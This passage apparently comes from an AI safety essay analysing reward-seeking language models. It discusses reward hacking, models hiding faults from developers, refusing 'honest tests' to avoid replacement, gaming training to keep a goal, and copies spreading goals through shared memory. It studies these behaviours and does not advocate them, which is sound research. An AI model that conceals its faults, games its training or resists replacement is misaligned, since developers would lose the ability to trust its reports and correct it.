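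This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the late version did. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show whether the model cared about later episodes, because the benefit of breaking the promise would come within the task. An *on-episode reward-seeker* wants reward only in the current episode, while a *beyond-episode reward-seeker* also wants it in later ones, perhaps for every copy of the model that runs on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The second kind is more worrying because it has a reason to hide its faults from developers and to help other copies gain control of their rewards.

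### Arguments about the scope of that goal

If episodes never affect one another during training, a model that seeks reward only within the current episode behaves the same as one that seeks reward across episodes, and both earn the same rewards. The gradients then can't favour either, so the outcome depends on what the model was like before and which goal is easier to learn. Carlsmith makes the same point about an agent that collects gold coins for ten minutes at a time, which could learn to want coins within the ten minutes or coins for ever. If a network has never needed to detect where an episode ends, training may not make that boundary part of its goal.

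Training before reinforcement learning might incline language models toward the broader goal. Their training texts usually describe an AI system as a single named entity, and companies often train a character meant to be the same in every conversation. A model that begins to pursue reward could therefore treat the reward given to any of its copies as its own. This is speculative, because a little training may be enough to change a model's sense of what it is.

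When episodes do interact, training starts to favour the narrower goal. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and then, in a separately rewarded episode, developers ask it to confess. Confessing earns 1 point but leads them to fix a loophole that would have earned the model 5 more points in future tasks. An on-episode reward-seeker confesses, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker may stay silent. Training makes silence less likely because it earns nothing in the confession episode, and the later 5 points aren't credited to it. Similarly, a model that neglects its own part of a shared program to help other copies with theirs will lose reward if developers score each part separately.

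A beyond-episode reward-seeker could avoid this correction by confessing during training to keep its goal for later. To do so, it would have to predict how training would change it and plan accordingly. It already tracks how people assess it, so it has part of the necessary knowledge. But it also has more chances to pursue its goal during training than a system whose goal is to build as many paper clips as possible, because extra reward for other copies is often available and paper clips are not. Each time the model takes that reward, training weakens the goal. The required change is also small, because the model can keep pursuing reward and only has to stop counting reward from other episodes.

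Developers may inadvertently favor models that care about later episodes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its training inside a sealed environment. A model that wants only current reward should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then replace it. A model that cares about later episodes has a reason to refuse, to avoid being replaced. If developers discard the models that accept, a larger share of those that remain may care about later episodes. The tests could also mislead developers because a model that doesn't believe the offer may refuse it whatever its goal.

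The narrower goal seems more likely where episodes often interact, mainly because current models are probably not good at protecting a goal from training. There is much less reason for confidence where episodes are isolated. Both conclusions assume that the model has a general goal of getting reward. But knowing that it should score well does little to help a model write a compiler, so training might instead produce a collection of habits that happen to score well.

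Højmark and colleagues' method could help settle the question. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents implying that a note left in a shared file will raise the scores of later copies, and another on documents implying that nobody will read the note. If writing the note slightly lowers the current episode's reward, an on-episode reward-seeker would not write it in either case, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker would tend to write it only in the first.

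### Memory, shared weights and continual training

In practice, it can be hard to tell where one episode ends and the next begins. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, which need not match a conversation. If a model cheats and then confesses in the same conversation, the confession is a separate episode if it has its own reward. If 20 copies of a model work on different parts of a program and receive one reward for the result, all their work belongs to one episode.

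Memory lets one episode affect the next without any change to the weights. An agent's notes, like the previous move in the game test, help determine how well the next episode can go. If each episode has its own reward, ordinary policy gradients don't reward an agent for writing notes that help the next one. The training Jiang and colleagues used rewards whatever helps the next attempt, whether that is a lesson about Minesweeper or a way to fool the grader. Notes can also carry goals, and Redwood Research suggests that changes in a model's values during use could spread between copies through stored memories and shared context.

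Shared weights also connect episodes, because an update based on one copy's episode changes every copy. A habit that earns reward in one episode therefore appears in all the copies. This doesn't by itself reward copies for helping each other. A copy that monitors another copy's work may be rewarded for catching mistakes, and Redwood Research expects an on-episode reward-seeker in that position to report them, though a beyond-episode reward-seeker might not.

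Continual training removes Carlsmith's limit, which depends on training having an end date. If a company keeps updating an assistant while people use it, today's advice can affect the data for next month's update. The gradients may still credit each conversation only with its own rating, as they did with each click in the simulated news service. But if the company also tests eight versions of the assistant every month and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it adds an outer loop with a one-month horizon. A version that makes customers dependent on it could then be selected, even though no rating rewarded that.

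This selection is fairly weak. Choosing one version out of eight each month provides at most three bits of information, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights after every batch of conversations. Cooperation was also less common in the game test when populations were small and copying was rare. The company could weaken the selection further by giving each version new customers every week (a form of context swapping), but it would then learn less about which version people want to keep using.
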